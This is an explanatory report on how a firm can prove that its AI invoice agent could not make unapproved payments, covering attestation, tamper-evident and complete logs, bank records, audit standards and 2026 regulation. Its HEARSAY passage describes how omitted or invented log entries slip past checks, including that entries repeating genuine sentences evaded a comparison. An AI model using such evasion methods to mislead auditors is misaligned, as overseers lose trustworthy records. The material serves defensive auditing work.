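Attestation can already cover a large model. In a pilot by Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in a protected environment on an Nvidia graphics processor while outside organisations tested it with private questions. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5 per cent. The larger delays that Jin and colleagues reported came from encryption and from passing network traffic through proxies.

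| | Remote attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | A machine loaded particular software | A result follows from hidden data by a published rule |
| What the verifier trusts | The manufacturer or cloud platform, and the machine's physical host | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
| Cost in 2026 | Under 5 per cent more computation in one system, answers 25 to 38 per cent slower in another | Prohibitive for large language models, much lower for small computations |
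| What it can cover in 2026 | A gateway, a guardrail or a whole model | Simple rules and selected neural networks |
| What it leaves open | Flaws in the software, and other machines with the same powers | Whether the data are true and complete, and what happened outside them |

A proof about the bank's records could help the invoice firm, which doesn't need one about its model. Suppose the customer wants to check the result, but the firm doesn't want her to see its suppliers and prices. The bank signs the June statement and the list of releases. The firm then proves that it holds bank-signed records in which every debit either matches a release for the same amount and account number or falls under one of the two exceptions. Comparing a few hundred entries takes far less computation than running a language model, so the proof should be manageable to produce.

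The customer would learn that no unapproved debit appears in the bank's records for June, without learning anything about whom the firm paid. She would have to trust the bank to keep accurate and complete records. To judge what the agent could have done, she would still need evidence of which tokens and approval rules were in force.

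## Keeping records that can show an action did not happen

The auditor now has evidence of which restrictions applied, but has to rely on logs to find out what happened in June. A single log entry may be enough to prove that a payment took place. To conclude that no unapproved payment took place, the auditor has to know that the log has integrity, meaning nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and that it is complete, meaning every payment has an entry. Completeness is harder to establish because a missing entry leaves nothing to examine.

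### Protecting a log of five entries

Suppose the harness writes these entries on the morning of 12 June:

1. 09:00, read an invoice from the packaging supplier
2. 09:01, created a draft payment of 4,200 euros
3. 09:02, read an invoice from a courier
4. 09:03, asked the gateway to pay the courier 40 euros and received a refusal
5. 09:04, created a draft payment of 40 euros

Entry 4 is awkward for the firm because it shows that the agent tried to pay without approval, so somebody may want to remove it before the audit. This would be easy with most agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, and *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident records in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

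A hash chain makes such changes visible. The harness stores a hash with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous hash, much as AMD's processor measures pages of memory:

*h*(*k*) = hash(*h*(*k* − 1), entry *k*)

In a log of five entries, where each hash is computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, a check will find a mismatch at entry 4 if someone changes that entry, or at entry 5 if someone deletes entry 4. But anyone who can write to the file can also recompute the hashes after the change, and deleting entry 5 leaves a valid chain of four entries.

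A Merkle tree combines the hashes of log entries in pairs. With five entries, the harness hashes each one, combines the hashes of entries 1 and 2 and those of entries 3 and 4, combines the two results, and then adds the hash of entry 5. The last hash, called the root, depends on all five entries. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the firm supplies that entry and three hashes (for entry 1, for entries 3 and 4 together, and for entry 5), and the auditor recomputes the root. For a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses this method to let a firm keep its entries encrypted and disclose them one at a time. The method is less helpful for proving an absence, because the auditor has to read every entry to learn that none records a payment by the agent.

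Sequence numbers show when an entry is missing between two others. They are most useful if the program assigns each number before sending the entry to storage, because an entry lost on the way then leaves a gap.

A signed checkpoint records the number of entries in the log and the latest hash. If the auditor receives one at 09:05, nobody can later rewrite the five entries without contradicting it. The checkpoint does not protect entries written after it, so the firm should send new ones often.

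| What someone does | Hash chain | Merkle root in the same file | Sequence numbers | Checkpoint held by the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the amount in entry 4 | Exposed | Exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Deletes entry 4 | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Swaps entries 3 and 4 | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Deletes entry 5 | Not exposed | Exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
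| Deletes entry 4, renumbers the rest and recomputes every hash | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Carries out an action and never enters it | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

In *Agent-Native Telemetry*, He and Yu (2026) combined all four of these protections in a logging system and altered its stored logs 500 times by changing, removing or cutting off entries. The system detected every alteration, and the protections added less than one byte per entry.

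### The event that nobody entered

Suppose instead that the harness sends the request at 09:03 but writes no entry for it. The log then has four entries, numbered 1 to 4, with a valid chain, a correct root and a matching checkpoint. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its goals, because the recorder can protect only the entries that reach it.

Zhao proves that a better seal would not help. In his model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records. It may leave out an action, but it never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as a bank, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter those records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records. A rule for reading the records is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when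 the claim is false.

A sound rule must return "undecidable" if the same records are consistent with the claim being true and with it being false. This is the central lemma, and it is the same argument that applied to the second gateway.

Three corollaries follow:

- **Coverage.** If an action that breaks the policy could always have taken place without changing the independent records, no sound rule ever returns "supported". This is the auditor's position if the harness's log is the only record. For every world in which the agent behaved, there is another with the same log and one more payment.
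- **Authorisation.** If the policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, the independent records must show that approval. Otherwise there is a world with the same records in which nobody gave it. For the invoice firm, a bank record that shows the finance manager's approval but not the account number would be insufficient.
- **Completeness.** Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the audited party's own entries cannot make up for missing coverage, because an omitted action changes none of them.

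Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting one. If the records establish one action within the claim's scope, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, the claim must be false, however many other records are missing. By contrast, even ten thousand flawless entries in the harness's log could not support the invoice firm's claim.

The results depend on the independent writer being accurate and outside the firm's control. They also give only necessary conditions. Zhao notes that support requires other measures besides independent records, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

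### Five states of the evidence for one claim

Zhao illustrates this with the email agent whose firm promises that a person approves every external email. The auditor may receive the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Zhao goes through five states of the evidence, the last four of which each concern a particular email:

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
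|---|---|---|
| A | Only the configuration, which lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step | The claim about March is undecidable, because a configuration contains no record of emails |
| B | All three logs, which agree on the recipient and the attachment, with an approval logged four seconds before delivery | This email met the policy, but the others still need checking |
| C | A delivery, a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and no grant in the server's complete log | The claim about March is contradicted |
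| D | An agent log that names no grant, and no server log for that hour, because the firm lost it when moving its storage | Undecidable for this email, because the grant may have existed |
| E | A signed and chained agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth email, because nobody knows who sent it |

Zhao considers it an error to report a violation in state D because no surviving record contains the grant, although the auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion-detection systems reason about time, similarly requires those systems to report a claim as undetermined instead of false when the evidence does not settle it. The survey found no detection system that reasons formally about whether its evidence is complete.

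State E shows that a vendor's "tamper-proof logs" can still be incomplete, because every seal is intact but the log is missing one email. The agent may have sent that email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao's remedy is for the gateway to record which program sent each email. The invoice firm can avoid doubt about who sent an email by never letting a person use the agent's token.

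Zhao invented these records for teaching and has not tested the method on a real audit.

### What harnesses leave out

*HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log that the framework writes itself, in one case with a checksum, and the other 13 keep no such log. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another vendor also found no independently checkable record in any of the frameworks.

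They then added a hash chain to the coding agent aider's own record and made aider record false information. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, which was correct, since nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

Omissions also occurred without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, the saved records of 19 of 28 runs lacked calls that the model had made. Nothing in the records was false, but they would have misled an auditor who wanted to know what the agent had attempted.

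Dai and colleagues also tested whether careful readers could notice a problem. They took 115 records and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or added. Three language models and a panel of people judged originals and copies separately. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the results of a mechanical check against an outside ledger on a different set of runs:

| Who checked | Altered records identified | Clean records wrongly called altered |
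|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85 per cent | 42 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Three people, by majority | 37 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Comparison with the ledger | 97 per cent (64 of 66) | 0 per cent (0 of 84) |

The ledger works because a harness has to call the model and act on its environment, and a separate process can log both. This process logged every request to the model, every reply, every program started and every file changed. The harness could not write to the ledger, and its only connection to the outside went through the logging process. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record, counting ledger items missing from the record as omissions and record items with no match in the ledger as inventions or changes.

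The figures of 64 and 0 come from 84 runs with GPT-5.5, for which Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before the first run. The search for omissions reported some in 15 of the 84 clean records, but these were calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. An earlier test shows why fixing the rules first mattered. In that test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Dai and colleagues reduced this to one by adding exceptions after they had seen the records.

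They also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A stricter check, which lets each genuine sentence count only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

The ledger will also be wrong if a harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in its own record. Dai and colleagues simulated this by changing failed software tests to passes before the model saw them. The log of messages did not reveal the changes, but the log of programs contained the true result in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked for this by obtaining the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5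 runs, and every copy matched. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and involved only five harnesses, so the detection rates may not hold for an agent that works for a month.

The invoice firm's claim is about payments, which the bank already records separately, so the firm doesn't need a ledger of everything its agent reads and writes. If the claim were about files on the rented machine, no one else would be keeping a record unless the firm arranged for it.

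### When an empty search means that nothing happened

Suppose the auditor searches the gateway's log for a payment request from the agent that the gateway allowed in June, and finds none. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) distinguishes three conclusions that people might draw from this, each of which needs more support than the one before:

- The search retrieved no such record. There may be one that it did not retrieve.
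- No such record exists in the material open to the auditor. This requires grounds for thinking that the search covered every relevant source, including duplicates, and that nobody had deleted anything from the period.
- No such record had arrived by a certain time. This requires a history of what arrived and when, because a record that is missing today may have existed in June.

The record must also cover the period and type of action in question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which tests how well language models reason about missing evidence, accepts a negative answer only if the evidence is complete for the question asked. A complete log of drafts from May, for example, would not show whether the agent wrote drafts in June or made card payments in May.

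He and Yu state when a search can certify that an event did not occur. They group log entries into batches and require five things for the period in question:

1. Every batch has a valid signature.
2. The hash chain between batches is unbroken.
3. No sequence number is missing.
4. The verifier has the exact definition of the type of record, so it reads each field as the writer intended.
5. The highest sequence number agrees with a checkpoint that someone else holds.

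If all five are true and an exhaustive search finds no matching entry, He and Yu prove that no such event was "observed and accepted by trusted instrumentation" in that period. They tried this on 60 questions about whether a healthy service had suffered a fault, and the system correctly certified all 60 negative answers. With ordinary logs, AI agents wrongly blamed a healthy service 26.7 per cent of the time. In 30 further trials, the researchers made the network drop some data. The system reported a gap in 28 trials and a cut-off log in the other two, so it never certified a negative answer from incomplete data.

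The words "observed and accepted" limit the result to recorded channels. He and Yu assume that the programs producing and collecting the entries are honest. If an application never reports an event to the producing program, no sequence number is missing and all five conditions still hold. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) similarly points out that a checker can read every page of a log without showing that every channel was recorded. If a script on the invoice firm's machine contacted the bank directly, even a perfect search of the gateway's log would not find it.

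Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose making the list of channels part of the evidence. The organisation signs and publishes it before the agents start work, naming the channels it will record and the known ones it won't. Each recorded channel has its own counter, so a missing record leaves a gap in the count. An action through an unrecorded channel leaves no gap, but the list lets an investigator distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody planned to collect. The design has not been built, and the organisation could still forget to list a channel.

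Completeness can also follow from how a system works. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, prove that every lasting change has a log entry under three conditions:

- Only one component holds credentials that can make such changes.
- Before each change, that component must send an entry to a recorder and wait for a signed receipt.
- Nobody has obtained the recorder's signing key.

The log is complete if every change has to go through the component and the component cannot act without the receipt. A leaked credential breaks this proof, because whoever has it can act without making an entry. To prove that its gateway's log is complete, the invoice firm therefore needs a reliable list of everyone and everything that holds a bank credential, which it also needs to prove that the agent cannot pay.

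If a gateway acts before writing its log entry, a crash between the two steps can leave the action unrecorded. Writing the entry first avoids this but may leave an entry for an action that never took place, which a second entry recording the bank's answer can resolve.

### What to record for "could not"

To support the claim that the agent could not pay without approval, the firm also needs records of the restrictions. Zhao points out that legal duties to keep logs don't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The firm has to work this out itself.

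Record-keeping should begin with refusals. If the gateway logs only the requests it allows, the log looks the same whether the gateway refused 20 payment requests or received none. A logged refusal with a stated reason is dated evidence that the restriction was working. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, requires a signed receipt for denied and postponed actions as well as allowed ones. The receipt includes the rule that matched, the reason and any approver.

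A well-behaved agent may go all month without a refusal. The firm could have a small program use the agent's token to request a one-cent payment every morning, so that the bank's log contains at least one refusal for each day in June. This tests the token's scope only once a day, so the firm would need other evidence for the hours in between.

The record should also show that a refused request had no lasting effect. Rhodes and Kang's checking program rejects a record in which a refused request leads to any lasting change. The program cannot detect a change that was not recorded, so the auditor should check the bank's statement for a payment matching the refused amount and payee.

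The firm also has to keep a history of its rules. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes receipts that tie each action to the exact policy documents that decided it. These receipts cover only the moments when the agent did something, but a "could not" claim also covers the hours when it did nothing. The firm therefore needs to record when each version of the rules started and ended, and the auditor checks that the versions together cover all of June without a gap. Each decision has to be judged by the version in force at the time, so a payment made at 14:00 was still permitted even if the director withdraws the permission at 15:00.

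Someone may also switch a rule off and on again without the change being recorded. The bank itself should record changes to the approval rule. For the gateway, the attestation reports attached to its requests show which rules it had loaded each time.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) adds a field for approvals that records whether the approval could have stopped the action. Some systems wait for an answer before they act, while others only import a record of the approval afterwards. Without this field, a log would show "approved" in both cases.

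Emergency overrides need the most detailed records because they suspend restrictions that the firm is trying to prove were in force. If the director switches off the approval rule for an hour, the claim can still hold, provided the agent had no way to start a payment during that time, for example because no PAY token existed. To check this, the auditor has to compare the histories of all the restrictions over the same hour.

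| Record | What it should contain | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The caller, the requested action with its amount and account number, the time, the rule and its version, the reason | The component that refused, preferably the bank |
| Version of the rules | The full text and its hash, with start and end times | The bank for tokens and approval rules, the gateway's attested software for its own rules |
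| Change to the rules | The old and new versions, the person who made the change under their own login, anyone who had to consent | The bank, or a log that the person making the change cannot edit |
| Emergency override | Who ordered it and why, what it suspended, start and end, what else remained in force, every action during it | The same writers, with a notice to the auditor when the override starts |

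### The June claim and the bank's statement

In July the auditor obtains the June records directly from the bank, so the firm has no chance to edit them. In the invented case, the auditor first checks whether the statement is complete. Unlike an agent's log, a bank statement includes balances:

84,310.20 (opening) + 131,450.00 (credits) − 118,276.45 (debits) = 97,483.75 (closing)

If the statement omitted a debit, the opening balance and the listed transactions would not add up to the closing balance of 97,483.75 euros, which also matches the balance at the start of July. The bank could in theory falsify the balances too, but it would then have to deceive the firm about how much money the firm has.

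The statement has 143 debits in June. The auditor adds two from early July, because they follow from requests that the bank received in June, and compares all 145 with the bank's log of releases:

- 140 match a release for the same account number. In 139 cases the amount is the same. The remaining debit is 12 euros higher than the release, and the bank's breakdown identifies the difference as a transfer fee.
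- Four are bank fees, and one is the direct debit for the rent.

Three of the debits on Monday 1 June come from releases on Friday 29 May, so the auditor also needs the release log for the end of May. One release has no matching debit because the finance manager cancelled the payment before the bank carried it out.

The auditor also compares the bank's list of drafts with the gateway's log. The bank received 131 drafts with the agent's token in June, but the log contains only 130. The missing one, for 320 euros, reached the bank from the gateway's network address on 16 June, a second before the gateway restarted. The gateway probably sent the request and crashed before logging it. No money moved, because the finance manager deleted the draft. But the auditor can no longer treat the log as complete, and checking the log's hashes would not have revealed the omission. The firm should change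 the gateway to log each request before sending it.

The bank's records are enough to establish that the agent caused no unapproved payment in June. For the claim that it could not have caused one, the auditor uses the bank's histories:

| Possible route | What the bank's history shows for June |
|---|---|
| A token that can start payments | The director cancelled the last PAY token on 29 May, and nobody created another |
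| A change to the approval rule | The last change was on 26 May, when the director removed the exemption for small payments |
| A new administrator | None |
| A payment with the firm's debit card | The director blocked the card on 27 May, and it stayed blocked |
| A new direct debit, which a company could set up with the firm's account number | Since 27 May the bank has accepted only the landlord's |
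| A payment request with the agent's own token | The bank refused the daily one-cent test on all 30 days, each time because of the missing PAY scope |

The agent could still have released payments by finding and using the finance manager's or the director's password, and the 140 releases in the log would look the same if it had. If the bank accepts a password from any device, the auditor has only the firm's own list of what was on the machine, and the claim is undecidable by Zhao's lemma. If the bank accepts releases only from registered phones, its list of devices for June can settle the matter, provided that the agent could not access either phone.

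## Presenting the evidence to auditors, customers and regulators

The invoice firm now has a worksheet, a solver's result, test reports, attestation reports and the bank's records. An auditor who received these without an explanation would have to work out what each contributes. The firm therefore has to explain why, taken together, they mean that the agent could not have caused an unapproved payment in June.

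### From evidence to an argument

Suppose the bank accepts releases only from registered phones, and its list for June contains just two, the finance manager's and the director's. The firm can then argue as follows:

1. Money can leave the account only through a payment that a program starts with a token, a draft that somebody releases in the app, a card payment, a direct debit or the bank's own fees.
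2. No token that could start a payment existed in June.
3. The card was blocked, and the bank accepted only the landlord's direct debit.
4. Only the two registered phones could release a draft, and the agent could use neither.
5. Nobody changed any of this during June.

If all five statements are true, so is the claim, so anyone who doubts the claim must doubt at least one statement and can say which. A forgotten route would most likely make statement 1 false. The firm compiled the list of routes by trying to think of them, but the bank knows which kinds of debit its systems can make. The firm should therefore ask the bank to confirm the list in writing, and ask whether bank staff would act on a payment order that arrives by email. If they would, an agent that can send email might not need a token.

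The firm's gateway does not appear in the argument. Since the director cancelled the last PAY token, the bank's checks have been enough, and the gateway is a second barrier. A reader should be able to see this from the evidence table, so its last column gives the consequence for the claim if an entry turns out to be wrong:

| Part | Evidence | Who answers for it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
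| Claim | The worksheet, agreed with the auditor in May | The director | There is nothing definite to check |
| Enforcing component | The bank's check on tokens and its approval rule | The director for the settings, the bank for its software | The claim loses its main support |
| Ways for money to leave | The bank's written confirmation of the list | The bank's account manager | A route may have been open |
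| Rule analysis | The solver's result for the gateway's rules, and the search through the graph of services | The gateway's developer | The claim stands, because no PAY token existed |
| Tests | The results from 28 May and the bank's 30 refusals in June | The tester | Only the bank's documentation shows how its check behaves |
| Attestation | The reports attached to the gateway's requests | The gateway's developer | The claim stands, because no PAY token existed |
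| Records of payments | The statement and the log of releases, sent by the bank to the auditor | The bank's account manager | An unapproved debit may have gone unnoticed |
| Records of restrictions | The bank's histories of tokens, approval rules, administrators, the card, direct debits and phones | The bank's account manager | A route may have been open for part of June |
| Assumption about the phones | Signed statements that the agent had no access to them | The finance manager and the director | A release no longer shows that a person approved |
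| Assumption about the bank | The contract, and any independent report on the bank's controls | The bank | The claim may be false even though every other entry is right |
| Known gap | One draft missing from the gateway's log on 16 June | The gateway's developer | Already counted: the bank's records include the draft |

Answering for an entry means signing that it is true, explaining it to the auditor and giving notice if it stops being true. Infosecurity Magazine likewise recommends naming an owner for each question an organisation should be able to answer about its agent. The tester should not be the developer who built the gateway, because people tend to test for the mistakes they have already thought of.

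### What each verifier can see and ask for

The customer sees only what the vendor chooses to show her, but she can set conditions before she signs a contract. Zhao advises her to make the vendor name the writer of each record, and to ask whether she or an auditor she chooses can obtain it. If the vendor advertises tamper-proof logs, she should ask which record the agent does not write. If the vendor relies on an evaluation, she should ask which version it tested and how the score compares with that of a trivial method. In one of Zhao's examples, a tool for finding agents with excessive permissions scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601.

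The auditor can get records directly from the bank, with the firm's consent, and can choose what to test.

A regulator may have legal powers to demand evidence but little time for each firm. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes that organisations practise reconstructing one recent case from their records, within perhaps 72 hours. The file should include the model, instructions and main settings in force at the time, and the approvals for any changes. To test a claim that an agent cannot make payments, the regulator could pick a moment instead of a case and ask what prevented the agent from paying at 14:00 on 12 June. The firm would then have to produce the tokens, approval rules and registered phones as they stood at that minute. This evidence would support the claim only for that minute. If the firm could not produce it, that would reveal a gap in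 the records but would not prove wrongdoing.

### One date or a whole period

Many service providers already give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the provider's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for these reports, which come in two types. A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

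Suppose the invoice firm had a Type I report dated 1 June. The report would support the conclusion that the approval rule, if left on, prevents unapproved payments. If the director switched the rule off on 12 June, the report would still be correct, but the firm's claim about the whole of June might be false. That claim needs the kind of evidence that goes into a Type II report.

Even a Type II report may be too weak to support an exclusion claim, because auditors often test only a sample. If only one of the 145 debits is unapproved and the auditor picks 25 at random, the chance of missing it is 120/145, or about 83 per cent. The auditor may also give a favourable opinion after finding that a control failed once, if the failure was minor in relation to the whole. An unapproved payment of 40 euros is trivial in the firm's accounts, but it contradicts the claim if the agent caused it. The firm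 and the auditor should therefore agree that the auditor will check every debit and the full history of every restriction, and will reject the claim if there is a single exception.

The bank may have its own Type II report. If that report covers June and the systems that check tokens and approvals, it supports the assumption about the bank's software. Such reports usually list precautions that customers must take, such as protecting their logins, and the firm's auditor still has to check those.

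Verifiers also need to know how much assurance the auditor offers. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial information, has two levels:

- **Reasonable assurance.** The auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states the conclusion positively. For example, "In our opinion, the agent could not cause money to leave the account without a person's approval."
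- **Limited assurance.** The auditor does less work and states the conclusion negatively. For example, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the agent could do so."

The level of assurance is a separate choice from the period. A SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance whether it is Type I or Type II.

Limited assurance does not suit exclusion claims well. An auditor who has looked at few routes can truthfully write that nothing came to their attention, even if another route was open, and a customer may take this as confirmation that no other route was. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor should call the claim undecidable instead of using the weaker wording. The invoice firm should ask for reasonable assurance for 1 to 30 June, which it can probably afford because there are only one account and 145 debits to check. Reasonable assurance is still a professional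 judgement and can be wrong.

### What secrecy prevents

Firms often have good reasons to withhold information, but the effect on a verifier depends on what they withhold.

Secrecy about the model does little to weaken the invoice firm's claim, because the bank's refusals do not depend on the model. The auditor does not need to see the model's weights or training data. If the firm had relied on the model's own refusals, the auditor would have needed access to the exact version the firm used in June, which the vendor might not have allowed.

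Redacting evidence to protect customers and suppliers can make it impossible to check. If the invoice firm blacks out the account numbers in the log of releases, nobody can compare them with the statement. The Regulatory Review accepts redaction, summaries and controlled access as long as a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. The firm could replace each account number with the same code in both documents, but someone who has seen the originals must then confirm that it did so consistently.

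An enforced restriction should still work when an attacker knows the rules, so a firm loses nothing by saying that its agent's token lacks the PAY scope. It has better reasons to keep quiet about flaws it has not yet repaired, but a verifier who is told only that "some issues remain" cannot tell whether one of them would let the agent make a payment.

An auditor bound by confidentiality can read everything and publish only a conclusion. The customer then has to rely on the auditor's competence and independence, even though the firm usually pays the auditor. She can reduce this reliance, without learning any supplier's name, by asking for the worksheet and a list of the records the auditor examined, who wrote them, every exception, and anything the auditor requested but did not receive.

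An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for months with access similar to an employee's. They can see a rule change on the day it happens and run tests without notice, whereas a visiting auditor has to reconstruct events from records. The arrangement is better suited to an AI developer whose models and safeguards change every week than to a firm with one invoice agent. However, the company controls the evaluator's access and perhaps also what they may publish. The contract should therefore state which systems the evaluator may enter without asking, and whom they may tell if the company refuses a request. An evaluator may also become less critical after months with the same colleagues, so the company should change evaluators from time to time.

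### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk because of their use or the product they belong to. An agent that handles supplier invoices probably isn't one of them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in its Annex I. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

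Three articles matter for claims about agents:

- **Records.** The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events over its lifetime. The events must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- **Human oversight.** The European Commission's edition of *Article 14* requires that people can monitor a system, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. In general it does not require them to approve each action in advance.
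- **Security.** The European Commission's edition of *Article 15* requires resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

Articles 12 and 14 come close to an exclusion claim in one case, where they require both an approval and a record of it. When a system for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, identifies somebody, the organisation using it may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for some police and border uses. The system's logs must identify the people who took part in the check. But the Act does not require anyone else to keep a second record, so a missing entry might go undetected.

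For all other high-risk systems, Article 12 requires records but does not specify which ones would prove that an agent could not do something, so a firm could comply fully and still lack that proof.

The 2026 regulation also gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over the companies it supervises directly. The office can appoint independent auditors and order these companies to keep documents, explain their AI systems and provide access to them. If a company does not cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover.

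In the United States, Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the bill requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to have an independent audit every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. The law also requires developers to have a frontier AI framework, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A claim about one customer's payments would therefore normally fall outside the framework.

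Confidentiality also limits checking under the Illinois law. DLA Piper (2026) notes that auditors get access to all the material they need but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports. Developers must keep these reports for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should still exist if a court or a later law requires its disclosure.

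At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, calls for each company to ensure that "its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

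That is an exclusion, but nobody could check it as written because it does not define "unintended" or specify a time period. The external auditor is to assess whether the controls operate as intended, which is similar to what a Type II report covers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both report a successful audit after very different checks.

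Standards bodies are working on more detailed guidance, most of which is still in draft. Zhao compared the documents available in September 2026:

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 300-1, a first draft from the US standards institute | How to document datasets and models | Whole systems, so there is no field for an approval rule or a gateway |
| NIST AI 200-2, also a first draft | How to evaluate AI systems, with a warning that benchmarks often measure proxies | Whether a result holds in a new deployment |
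| IETF's AI Identity Management System, a working draft | How agents obtain permission, and which fields an audit record needs | The policy itself, and details such as the recipient of a message |
| ISO/IEC 24970, a final draft | Logging for AI systems | Not known, because Zhao could not read the draft |
| OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published by a software security organisation | Common security risks of agents, with advice to log details such as recipients | Which records would settle a claim |

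The IETF draft is the most useful of these for the invoice firm, because it states that a confirmation in an agent's own interface is not authorisation. It also requires tamper-evident audit records. But its minimum fields include only the requested action, so an entry could read "create draft" without the 4,200 euros or the account number, and the auditor could not match it to a release. The draft imposes no legal duty, and Zhao found no rule in the documents he could read that specifies which records would settle a particular claim.

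### What a bare action log cannot show

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, asks when a record can support a legal finding at all. He starts from a bare action log, which shows only that an action took place, when it did and whether the system permitted it. He argues that such a log cannot support four findings that a regulator or court might need:

| Finding | What the log lacks | Example from the invoice firm |
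|---|---|---|
| Protected data left the controlled environment | The legal category of the data, and whether the channel led outside | The agent sent a file, but the log does not show that it contained bank details |
| A person was able to intervene | Who had the authority to stop the action, and how much time they had | A payment left at 9:02, but the log does not show whether it would have waited for an answer |
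| An information barrier held | Whether the information sent came from the protected source | The agent read a confidential contract and later wrote to a supplier, but nothing links the two |
| Delegated authority was valid when used | The scope of the permission, and whether anyone had withdrawn it | The token worked at 14:00, but the director may have withdrawn the permission at 13:55 |

According to Janssen, a record can support such a finding only if it assigns events to the relevant legal category, for example by marking a file as personal data. It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as the link between a permission and the moment of its use. Hash chains provide neither, because they only protect what is already in the record.

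The argument is sound but limited, because Janssen defines the bare log as lacking the information that the findings need. It does not establish whether companies' logs are this bare, and he concedes that his criterion would be trivial if they already contained these details. He plans to give three groups of experts the same cases, with more detailed records for each successive group. If the group with bare logs did as well as the group with the fullest records, his criterion would be false or trivial. He has not yet published results.

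*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related argument that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI systems share work, because many failures come from unclear delegation or breakdowns in oversight.

The invoice firm's claim requires even more evidence than Janssen's four findings do, because it also covers the hours in which the agent did nothing. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, says an audit trail should show, among other things, the controls in force at the time. For an exclusion claim, the records must show those controls for the whole period, so the evidence table has a separate entry for the histories of the restrictions.

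### When a demonstration expires

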